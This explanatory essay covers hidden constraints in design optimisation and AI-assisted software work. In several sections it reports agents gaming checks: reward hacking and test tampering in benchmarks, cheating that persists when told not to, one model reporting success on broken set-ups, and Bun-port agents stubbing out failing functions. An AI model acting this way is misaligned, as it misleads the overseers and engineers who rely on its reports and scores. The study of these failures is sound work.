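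People had written the limits beforehand. The expanded stent had to be as wide inside as the original, and it could not shorten more or use more metal than the original did. Other rules ensured that it could be built, such as a minimum width of 0.57 mm for crown tips. A program built each proposal in CAD and checked it against these rules before the agent could simulate it.

The researchers set some of the limits after seeing a model exploit loopholes. In early trials, it twice proposed a longer stent, which reduces the percentage shortening without any real improvement, so they set the limit on shortening in millimetres. They also decided that any design that crashed the simulation would use up an attempt and count as a failure.

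Knowing what the part was also seems to have helped the model. In one trial, the researchers gave it the same numbers but replaced every physical description with a neutral name. The simulation holds the stent at three artificial support points, which put extra load on the crowns beside them. Without the descriptions, the model moved a link away from one of those crowns, adapting the design to supports that exist only in the simulation. This change brought no gain and increased shortening by 66%. With the descriptions, the model proposed a sensible change to the struts that lowered the score by 7.5%. Each result came from a single call, so chance may explain part of the difference.

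Tosca, given the same number of simulations, minimised the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. It lowered that stress by 39%, but strain built up beside the patches it could not move. The material data ended at a strain of about 0.18, and beyond that point the simulation held the stress constant however much the strain rose. Tosca's best valid design improved the researchers' score by 10%, but its most strained element was 5% worse than in the original. Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert might do better with a different Tosca set-up.

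The small number of attempts probably also helped the stent study avoid exploits. If one in 100 independent attempts produces an exploit, as in the beam example, the chance of at least one exploit is 13% in 14 attempts and 87% in the 200 attempts of the solar searches.

The 15 simulations covered expansion but left out crimping and damage to the metal. A colleague spent 39 hours of simulation time running one of the agent's designs through a more detailed, independent model of the whole deployment. This design preceded the one that reached 32%, and was 25% better than the original by the agent's score. In the detailed model, the same measure of crown strain was only 14% lower than the original's.

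| Result in the detailed model | Original | Agent's earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Porosity at the most damaged spot, fully expanded | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Stent diameter at which that spot begins to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Share of the metal past the failure threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Force needed for crimping | Baseline | About 16% more |

Porosity here means the volume of tiny voids that open in the metal as it tears. The worst spot improved a great deal, but more of the metal passed the threshold at which voids start to join, because the agent had spread the strain over a larger area. Facing crown tips also touched when the stent was fully crimped. The build rules require a gap of at least 0.5 mm between these tips, but only in the stent as cut. The extra crimping force and the touching tips both arise in a stage that the agent's simulation left out. The check supports the claim of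 a real improvement, though nobody knows how much of the later design's 32% would remain.

The results also depended on people setting up the simulation correctly. In a separate test, Starostina and colleagues asked six models to write a whole study. The task was to shape a stretched bar to minimize its strain, and the best answer was known to be a uniform bar. Five of the models set up a valid study in most of their sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine. In five sessions it never got its starting design to run, although in three of these the researchers had not yet fixed how error messages reached the model. In three other sessions, the simulation ran but measured something else. One used the wrong kind of material, one had a pulling force of zero, and one produced no strain. Qwen 3.5 accepted these set-ups and reported success. Yet when people supplied the set-up for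 a single stent crown, the same model lowered the peak strain by about 10%. An agent that can improve a design may still fail to notice that its simulation is measuring the wrong thing.

### What patches, second simulations and physical tests catch

A patch blocks a flaw that somebody has noticed. By the two-set argument, the next search may find another, and the score does not show whether any remain. Patching also tends to leave the small flaws, which engineers are most likely to mistake for real improvements. A fourfold gain looks suspicious, while a flaw that adds 3% looks like a modest success, such as the one the solar study ended with.

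An independent simulation can catch errors specific to one program. The finer mesh exposed the step in Tosca's plate, and a ray tracer that handled small distances differently would probably have stopped the rays at the slivers. A second simulation can also include a stage the first lacks, such as crimping, but it misses whatever both leave out. The floating panels would have passed a second optical simulation, however accurate its optics.

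The detailed model also has to stay out of the search. If engineers run a hundred finalists through it and keep the best, they begin to select for its errors too. The computation required makes this less tempting, since a run of the full stent model took 16 to 29 times as much processor time as the simpler one.

A physical test can reveal a missing rule that nobody has thought of. The foundry would discover the problem with a 2 mm arm when it tried to cast one, and the thin steel blade would buckle under its first load. For such rules, building a cheap prototype may be quicker than trying to list everything the specification omits.

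A search can also exploit the conditions of a physical test. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure a real chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it depended on physical quirks of the part of the chip where it had evolved, and it worked less well when he moved it to another part.

Dharna and colleagues recount another case, from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. They left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded a strong, steady output at 25,000 cycles per second, sampled for 2 milliseconds. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but when the researchers checked its output on an oscilloscope, a measurement the search had not optimised for, the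 frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio, with the circuit board's tracks serving as an aerial and the transistors amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. Testing real hardware did not prevent this exploit, because the score came from a short sample in one room.

Wear is harder to test because it takes time. A stent that expands perfectly in a bench test could still crack after months of heartbeats, and one good prototype does not show how much later units will vary. Starostina and colleagues report no physical test of the redesigned stents. In its final summary, the agent warned that its results were "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

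## Unwritten constraints in software

Software engineers can test the same code that customers will use, so they have much less trouble with inaccurate simulations than stent designers, who can only simulate the artery a stent has to work in. But a test checks only what somebody thought to check, so a change can pass every test and still break a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Rules that a codebase does not state

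People who maintain a program for years learn many unwritten rules. The examples in this table are invented, but rules of each kind are common.

| Kind of rule | Example | Where a trace may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Why a strange line exists | The program waits half a second before reconnecting, because an old scanner needs time to reset | A bug report from years ago |
| Which callers rely on undocumented behaviour | Another team's program needs rows in the order in which they happen to arrive | The other team's code |
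| Load limits | The database fails above 200 simultaneous connections | A report on a past breakdown |
| One customer's odd data | Two part numbers differ only by a leading zero | That customer's past orders |
| What reviewers will accept | The reviewers refuse to add an outside library for a small convenience | Comments on rejected changes |

An agent that could read everything in the right-hand column might work out some of these rules. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) calls such knowledge implicit, because someone could in principle infer it from other information. She keeps the word "tacit" for context that is undocumented and that people often have not consciously put into words. The code alone gives an agent limited help with either kind. Shaw says that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to recover a program's design from its code.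 They largely succeeded in finding the modules and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that led to that structure.

Sometimes even the code's owner doesn't know the rule. Shaw recounts a case from software that measures semiconductor wafers, in which a component collected some data purely for internal use. When its developer changed what it collected, other teams complained because they depended on data he had never published. Fixing a bug could also disrupt clients. If a component reads 2 nanometres too high, for example, a client program may already subtract 2, so correcting the component makes the client's result 2 nanometres too low. Interviewing the component's developer would not have revealed such rules, since they existed only in the clients' programs.

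### A change that passes every test

Suppose the bracket manufacturer's ordering program looks up parts in a table of 50,000 part numbers stored as text. An engineer asks an agent to reduce the table's memory use without breaking any tests. The part numbers in the tests contain only digits and never start with a zero, so the agent changes the table to store integers, which take less space, and all 40 tests pass.

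However, one customer still orders from the catalogue of a firm that the manufacturer took over. That catalogue lists a steel bolt as 0412, and the manufacturer's own catalogue lists a nylon washer as 412. The two numbers differ as text, but as integers both are 412. The customer's next order for 2,000 bolts goes out as 2,000 washers, and the program reports no error because part 412 exists. An engineer who had dealt with this customer would have known why the program stored part numbers as text, which looked like a waste of memory to anyone else.

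This is a silent error if the agent assumed that integers were safe, but an exploit if it tried several formats and kept the one that used the least memory, because the search led it to the flawed format.

A test checking that 0412 and 412 return different parts would have prevented the mistake, but only somebody who knows about the customer could write it. An engineer who doesn't know can still run past orders through the old and new versions and compare the results. If one order in 5,000 contains a number like 0412, a random sample of 1,000 orders has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 15,000 has a 95% chance. This method can reveal rules that nobody remembers, as long as the change isn't meant to alter the results. It would still miss a customer who orders once a year if the sample covers only recent months.

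### METR's trial of experienced developers

If experienced developers rely on many unwritten rules, AI tools that lack those rules should help them less on code they know well. A trial at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) provides some early evidence. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools on each one.

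The developers forecast that AI would shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Most of the AI work used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result describes the tools of early 2025.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was "implicit repository context", undocumented knowledge of the code that the developers had and the AI lacked. One developer said the AI often behaved like a new contributor to the project. Another said the model lacked the context that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, and that this context was very hard to supply.

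It is unknown how much of the slowdown came from unwritten rules, because the evidence for their role consists of developers' remarks. The other four explanations were the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI's output. The slowdown was greater on tasks with which the developers had more experience. Their use of unwritten rules could explain this, but experts also have less to gain from help on familiar work. The researchers warn that their data are too limited for firm conclusions about any single factor. In at least one case the AI supplied knowledge of the code that the developer lacked, by finding a helper function for tests.

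METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

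Respondents to a survey that METR published in May reported much larger gains (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The follow-ups do not show how much of the later improvement, if any, came from better handling of unwritten rules.

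### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes the tests

Whether the people responsible for a project would accept an agent's work is a more direct measure of the problem than speed. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests written by AI. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote them as attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that grades solutions by running tests.

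The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier, without being told which changes humans had written. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

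Unwritten rules account for only part of this gap. Some rejected changes did not fix the original problem or broke other code, which are ordinary faults that the tests missed. The maintainers rejected others for code quality, which includes wordy code and departures from the project's standards. Some of those standards may have been in a contributors' guide that the agent could have read. METR does not count how many changes broke an unwritten rule.

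The human-written changes suggest why the reviewers' standard is hard to write down. The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once merged, yet rated around 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, since the problems were old and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. Still, it resembles Collins's example of the baker, in which the hard part is judging how far a product may vary and still be acceptable.

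The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after comments from a reviewer. Reviewers state the missing rule after the first attempt has broken it, so the study measures what the agents did before anyone corrected them. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review.

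### Incomplete tests and tampering with tests

The part-number change passed because the tests were incomplete. An agent can also pass by interfering with the tests, such as by altering the program that calculates its score. People call both reward hacking, and both produce the same report, that every test passed. Supplying the missing fact about the customer would have prevented the first, but an agent that alters the scoring program may already know exactly what the engineer wanted.

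*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) separates some of these behaviours. It gives agents multi-step tasks, such as processing data or reconstructing files, that can each be solved honestly. It records every command and file access, and scores correctness separately from whether the agent took an improper shortcut. One of its six categories is tampering, in which the agent changes the code or settings that measure its work. Another is fitting the visible checks, in which the agent writes something that handles the cases it can see but not the general problem. This second category ranges from copying expected answers into the program to producing a partial solution without realising it is incomplete.

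Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring attempts, so this type of training may encourage exploits. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Some models with rates near zero exploited more often on harder versions of the tasks.

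In 72% of the episodes, the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale for the exploit, and Thaman suggests that models often present these shortcuts as legitimate problem-solving. In one recurring pattern, an agent copied the answers from a file that the task description had not mentioned. No instruction had forbidden this, so it could seem that the agent merely lacked the unwritten rule that it should work out the answer itself.

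That explanation is incomplete, because stating the rule does not always solve the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reproduces the results of a 2025 METR test in which researchers added different instructions to a task.

| Instruction added | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
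| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The review does not report the number of runs, so the differences between instructions may be due to chance. But cheating remained common under every instruction, which suggests that the agent was not simply unaware of the rule. The test used models from 2025, but Rogero also describes later cases. For instance, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark. Findings are mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more often.

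Such behaviour can make a capability measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

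| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve the post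 before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### A port of half a million lines

Unwritten rules do not appear to be a serious obstacle for agents in every large codebase. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program he created for running JavaScript outside a browser, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate it. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the port took 11 days and ended with the test suite passing on all six platforms.

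Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that was not yet public. Some outside evidence suggests that the Rust version works. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of it inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Bun had not yet put it in a regular release.

The tests contained much of the knowledge. They made a million assertions, or individual checks, and were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could test both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Without those tests, Sumner would have had little chance of discovering which details the agents had changed.

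But the tests did not check every rule that Bun depended on. The team had run them on every change to the Zig version and still had to fix a long list of crashes and memory leaks. In many of these, the program had used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. The rule about which part of the program should release each piece of memory was partly in the code and partly in the engineers' heads. Rust's compiler enforces much of this rule, which was Sumner's main reason for switching to Rust.

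The old code supplied more of the missing knowledge. Sumner chose to translate it closely and had reviewing agents compare the first new files with the originals, so a strange line of code could survive even if nobody remembered why it was there. In the same way, people who copied a TEA laser reproduced its short lead without knowing that it mattered. An agent adding a new feature can't rely on copying in this way because it has no old version to work from.

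Sumner also supplied knowledge himself. Before the port began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to remain in memory. He then monitored the work for most of the 11 days and found more rules he had not thought to state. When one agent ran a command that set aside other agents' unsaved changes in a shared workspace, he banned such commands. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. This followed the instruction literally, but anyone on the team would have known that it defeated the purpose.

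The port is strong evidence that agents can preserve the behaviour of a very large program when they have its old code, a thorough test suite and an expert who notices when they go wrong. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a codebase with thin tests whose original developers have left.

### Doubling the output of a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, their company's technology chief announced that developers should use AI to double their output within a year. Merged pull requests per developer had nearly doubled in the tenth month after the announcement. Developers produced about 12% more when they began using AI, and the gain grew with continued use.

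The company's rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat, which suggests that AI-assisted changes did not often break unwritten rules. The estimated gain also changed little when only merged pull requests were counted, so reviewers do not seem to have rejected most of the extra work. The pull requests became larger, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces to reach the target, which would have been an example of Goodhart's law.

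These findings count against the view that missing knowledge spoils most AI-written code. They are weaker evidence about subtle errors, because a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the customer with the leading zero may not order for months. Human reviewers were the people most likely to notice such errors earlier, but they had less time to look because each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automatic review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

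The gain was also concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in legacy ones, as one would expect if older code depends on more unwritten rules. But the oldest code at this company was also in a different programming language from the newer services, and He and colleagues do not test which difference mattered. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on how much its developers could use the tools.

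Reviewers elsewhere seem to be commenting less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Over the period, human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines, both on changes written with AI and on changes written without it. The share of non-AI changes that received a formal human review held at roughly 80%. The paper takes the decline in comments as a sign of reduced attention. It could also mean that changes became longer while reviewers made about as many comments on each, but either way the code received less discussion per line.

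### Instruction files and automatic checks

One remedy is to write the rules in a file that the agent's harness loads into its context window at the start of each job. For the ordering program, one line could explain that part numbers are text because one customer orders both 0412 and 412. If the agent would break the rule only because it didn't know it, that line may be enough, just as one sentence about simulation length was enough to correct MatClaw's bad guess.

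Bun's porting guide shows that instructions of this kind can be part of a successful project, but not how much they contributed, because Sumner did not attempt the port without them. His later corrections suggest that it matters how a rule is enforced. To stop the agents from excusing bad workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any that needed a paragraph-long comment as justification. The workarounds and the empty placeholders stopped within a few hours. When some of Bun's tests threatened to use up the machine's memory and processor time, he decided that asking was not enough and set limits in the operating system.

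An instruction file also needs upkeep. Shaw notes that software documentation is hard to create and quickly goes out of date, and an agent may follow an old rule as readily as a current one. If the customer whose part numbers have leading zeros leaves, the line about those numbers could prevent a useful change for years unless someone removes it. Giving the reason for the rule helps here too, because an engineer can then check whether the customer has left.

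Agents can ignore written instructions more easily than automatic checks. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to files the task did not require, lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points. This was a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents solved as many tasks as before. The effect was larger than that of any instruction in METR's 2025 test, though the models and tasks were different. Rogero warns that agents sometimes look for another exploit when developers block one, so a firm should run its final tests where the agent can't edit them.

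Restricting access prevents tampering but doesn't supply missing rules. Someone still has to turn each rule into a test, and a badly written test can reject valid solutions. OpenAI points out that tests from real pull requests can be too strict as a general standard, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. For example, a test that requires the ordering program to store part numbers as text would reject a compact format that also keeps the leading zeros. A better test looks up 0412 and 412 and checks that they return different parts.

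Some of the other rules in the earlier table can become checks in the same way. A firm can cap the number of database connections, and a team that relies on the order of rows can give the data's owner a test that fails if the order changes. Only some of the standards reviewers apply can be automated. A program can reject a forbidden library, but a reviewer still needs time to read a change and decide whether it is too clumsy to maintain.

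To catch violations of rules that nobody has recorded, the firm can replay old orders through both versions of the software and ask someone who knows the customers to review the change. If both checks miss the problem, the customer will eventually return the washers, and the firm can use the complaint to write a forty-first test.

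## Getting the knowledge out of experts

Somebody usually knows the rule already, and asking them should cost less than learning it by shipping washers instead of bolts. But experts tend to leave out a good deal when they describe their own work, and some have reasons to withhold what they know.

### What a plain interview misses

A foundry engineer explaining how she judges a part may leave out the 4 mm minimum wall because she takes it for granted. In a study of such omissions published in 2012, Richard Clark and colleagues asked trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Those who described the procedure from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Only ten surgeons took part, and the fuller account used for comparison came largely from one of them, so the exact figure means little outside that study. For automation,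 it matters more that the surgeons left out decisions, because an agent can often find a sequence of actions in a manual but is less likely to find out there when an expert would depart from it.

### Interviews about past cases

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering the decisions behind skilled work. One of them is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. The interviewer asks the expert about one real incident rather than about how they work in general.

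The expert picks a case in which her experience changed the outcome. A foundry engineer might choose a pump cover that she sent back even though it met every rule in the design manual. She tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then arranges it as a timeline and marks each point where she made a judgement. For each one, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen, and what a newcomer would have missed. Finally, the interviewer changes the facts and asks whether she would have accepted the cover in another alloy or with a shorter rib.

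Discussing a real case helps an expert remember her reasons. She may recall that the molten metal had to run through a long, thin section and would have frozen before filling it, which gives the firm a limit and the reason for it. Asking her about the same case with some facts changed shows how far the limit applies.

The method depends on incidents, though, and a rule that everyone obeys doesn't produce any. People also tidy up their stories, so the expert may give a reason she worked out afterwards. As in an ordinary interview, she can't convey a physical skill this way.

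### Showing the expert a wrong design

Experts often find it easier to judge an answer than to state the rule behind it. Yu and Zhao consulted a chief operating officer and two branch managers for their bank agent, but these experts often could not explain their reasoning. The analysts therefore drafted a chain of likely causes, running from a missed deposit target back through customer visits and product sales to staffing. The experts could then confirm it: "Yes, that's the order I'd check things."

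That confirmation is fairly weak evidence, because agreeing with a sensible draft is easier than noticing what it lacks. A wrong draft gives the expert something to object to. An analyst shows her a design, asks what makes it unacceptable and what would fix it, writes down her answer as a rule, and produces a new design that follows the rule. They repeat this until she stops objecting.

The foundry engineer who never thought to mention the 4 mm limit will reject a drawing of the 2 mm arm at once. If the next draft has a 4 mm wall but a sharp inside corner, she will point out that the casting could crack there as it cools. Her objections give the firm two rules that an interview might have missed.

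An optimiser is a good source of wrong drafts because, by the two-set argument, its designs tend to break the constraints that the firm most needs to know. The expert may meet such a constraint in the optimiser's first draft. If the constraint comes into play in one ordinary draft in 20, she would have to review 59 ordinary drafts for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once.

This method recovers only the rules that an expert can apply by looking. It misses those that need a calculation, since nobody can tell by eye which of two similar steel bars will buckle. Some of the expert's objections may also be habit or taste, which may be why the maintainers rejected changes that their own projects had once merged. Asking her for a reason, or showing the same drawing to a second engineer, helps to separate a real constraint, such as a casting limit, from a preference.

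Developers can also use an expert's judgements without turning them into rules. *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, describes experts grading a model's work on qualities that no program can check, such as whether a design is attractive. Developers then train the model to earn higher grades. This can teach the model a judgement that nobody can put into words, but it turns the expert's opinion into a score, and the model may learn to please the grader.

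### Watching bricklayers

Sometimes the expert cannot state the rule and the finished work does not reveal it. Monumental, a Dutch start-up that builds bricklaying robots, interviewed masons early on while developing its machines. According to La Nación, the masons gave frustratingly vague answers, along the lines of "I've always done it that way". Studying thousands of finished walls would not have shown the best way to build one either.

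Hours of video showed that the masons vibrated their hand slightly as they pressed a brick into the mortar. The movement helps the mortar penetrate the pores of the brick, which makes a stronger bond, so Monumental designed its robots to reproduce it.

In Collins's terms this is somatic knowledge, and the case supports his view that people can in principle make such knowledge explicit. The masons did not have to explain anything, but somebody at Monumental had to pick that movement out of the recordings and work out what it was for. The recordings also include masons shifting their feet and tapping bricks with their trowels, and footage alone does not reveal which movements affect the wall. Building test walls with and without the vibration would show whether it has an effect, though La Nación does not mention such a test.

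### Inferring rules from recorded decisions

Many firms already have records of their experts' decisions in approved drawings, rejected drawings and comments on both. A person or a language model can look for a rule that fits those decisions.

Suppose the foundry rejected arms 2, 3 and 3.5 mm thick and accepted arms 4, 5 and 6 mm thick, and every arm was 60 mm long. These records fit a fixed minimum thickness somewhere between 3.5 and 4 mm, but they fit a minimum of one fifteenth of the length equally well. For a 120 mm arm, the first rule allows a thickness of 4 mm and the second requires at least 8 mm. More records of 60 mm arms can't show which rule is right, but asking the engineer whether a 120 mm arm could be 5 mm thick would. If the designers all knew the limit, they never submitted an arm that was too thin, so the records don't show that a limit exists.

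*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on mathematics tutoring. The data were short exchanges between tutors and primary-school pupils. Each exchange ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed their method into three steps: identifying the type of error, choosing a strategy and deciding on the intention behind it. At each step, the tutor picks from a menu of options.

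Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It listed eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. They also had it write one list from its general knowledge alone and another from the exchanges but limited to three steps.

They then tested each set of guidance with GPT-4o and with people. GPT-4o used each set to reply to 122 new mistakes. The 456 people had no experience of tutoring mathematics, and most had received one of the sets. Each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

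| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's list, without the exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's list from the exchanges, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's list from the exchanges, free format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-format list beat the experts' own framework in both tests, by 0.25 points for GPT-4o and 0.52 for the novices. Both differences were statistically significant, and the paper's title is based on this result.

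Most of the advantage came from a warmer tone. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.45 points higher on caring with the list than with the interview framework, but only 0.17 points higher on usefulness. The difference in usefulness was not significant in either test. The list's second step is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices who had the list opened with something like "Good try". In the interview framework, encouragement is one of many options. Engineers would care most about the equivalent of usefulness, where the evidence for the inferred rules is weakest.

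The format probably helped too. Novices can more easily follow an instruction to acknowledge the pupil's effort than one to choose from ten strategies. When Cho and colleagues limited the model to three steps, its list was no longer significantly better than the interview framework, and the novices who used it did marginally worse. Some of what looks like experts failing to explain themselves may come from giving novices a menu of options instead of a checklist.

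Several checks reduce the worry about the scoring. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings correlated well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71) and moderately on usefulness (0.54). The main result also held when Grok 4 Fast did the scoring and when two Claude models from 2025 did the whole job. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the experts' framework came out ahead.

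Cho and colleagues measured the quality of the replies but did not test whether the experts actually follow the eight steps. They could have tested this by using the list to predict which strategy an expert would choose for a new mistake, then comparing the prediction with the expert's actual choice. GPT-4o's replies with the list scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. The list is therefore a good guide by this measure, but a faithful account of the experts' method should lead to replies like theirs, not better ones. General tips on correcting students, from a college's web page for tutors, scored about as well overall, though the inferred list did better on usefulness. The list does seem to contain something specific to mathematics, but that could be sound teaching advice that GPT-4o already had and the exchanges brought out.

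A rule that fits the old cases for the wrong reason can fail when conditions change, for example on the first 120 mm arm. Until then, a firm may not mind, as long as the parts come out well.

### Writing the rules into an agent

A firm has to put its rules where the agent will apply them, however it obtains them. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this at Siemens. The company sells software that searches for good designs by running many simulations, and users often struggle to plot the results in a way that helps them choose a design.

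The researchers interviewed an expert on the software and an expert on visualisation for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking how they worked and having them talk through example tasks. The software expert's rules included checking whether the search had converged before drawing any conclusion. The visualisation expert wanted no more than two quantities on a history plot, which shows how values change during the search. This expert also wanted solid lines for quantities that had converged and dashed lines for those that had not.

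The researchers turned rules with a clear "if" and "then" into Python functions, whose results the system passed to the language model. They put design advice in the model's standing instructions. The first plots were uninformative and had visual flaws, so the researchers went back to the visualisation expert for more rules. Building the agent exposed gaps in the interviews, much as it exposed gaps in the written practice at GKN Aerospace.

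Twelve evaluators scored the plots from 0 to 3 for output quality. The baseline was a language model that could look up code examples and manuals but had none of the expert rules.

| Plot | Agent with expert rules | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Car battery, parallel plot of many variables | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Car battery, one quantity against another | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Car battery, history plot | 2.75 | 0.50 |
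| Electric motor, history plot | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| Suspension arm, one quantity against another | 2.50 | 1.42 |
| Average | 2.60 | 0.85 |

The reported 206% improvement is a rise in the average score from 0.85 to 2.60. That is a large gain on a scale from 0 to 3, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the evaluators had given the same verdicts on a scale from 1 to 4, the average would have risen from 1.85 to 3.60, an improvement of 95%.

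The baseline was also easy to beat. On both history plots, it drew 14 quantities on an axis with such a large range that the lines looked flat. Limiting the plots to two quantities and using a sensible scale fixes that, and these two plots showed the biggest gains. An instruction to keep plots readable might have produced some of the same improvement, but the researchers did not test one. They also did not test the Python functions and the design advice separately on the five plots, so it isn't clear which rules caused the improvement.

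The ratings also have weaknesses. Ulan uulu and colleagues took the five plots from a larger number of tests and call them representative without explaining how they chose them. They do not say whether the evaluators knew which system had made each plot. The evaluators ranged from a simulation expert with 20 years' experience to a business economist with one year of Python. Some figures in the text also disagree with the tables. For example, the baseline's average for the motor plot is 0.42 in the table but 1.00 in one passage of the discussion.

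The claim that the agent reaches expert level is based on its most common score being 3. The twelve evaluators did not score any plots by human experts. In a separate set of examples, the agent marked convergence correctly where a human engineer had drawn every line solid. But an expert's plot of battery designs showed that one unusual design used aluminium for most components and had no battery glue, and the agent could not detect such outliers. The rules covered how to draw a plot better than what to show in it.

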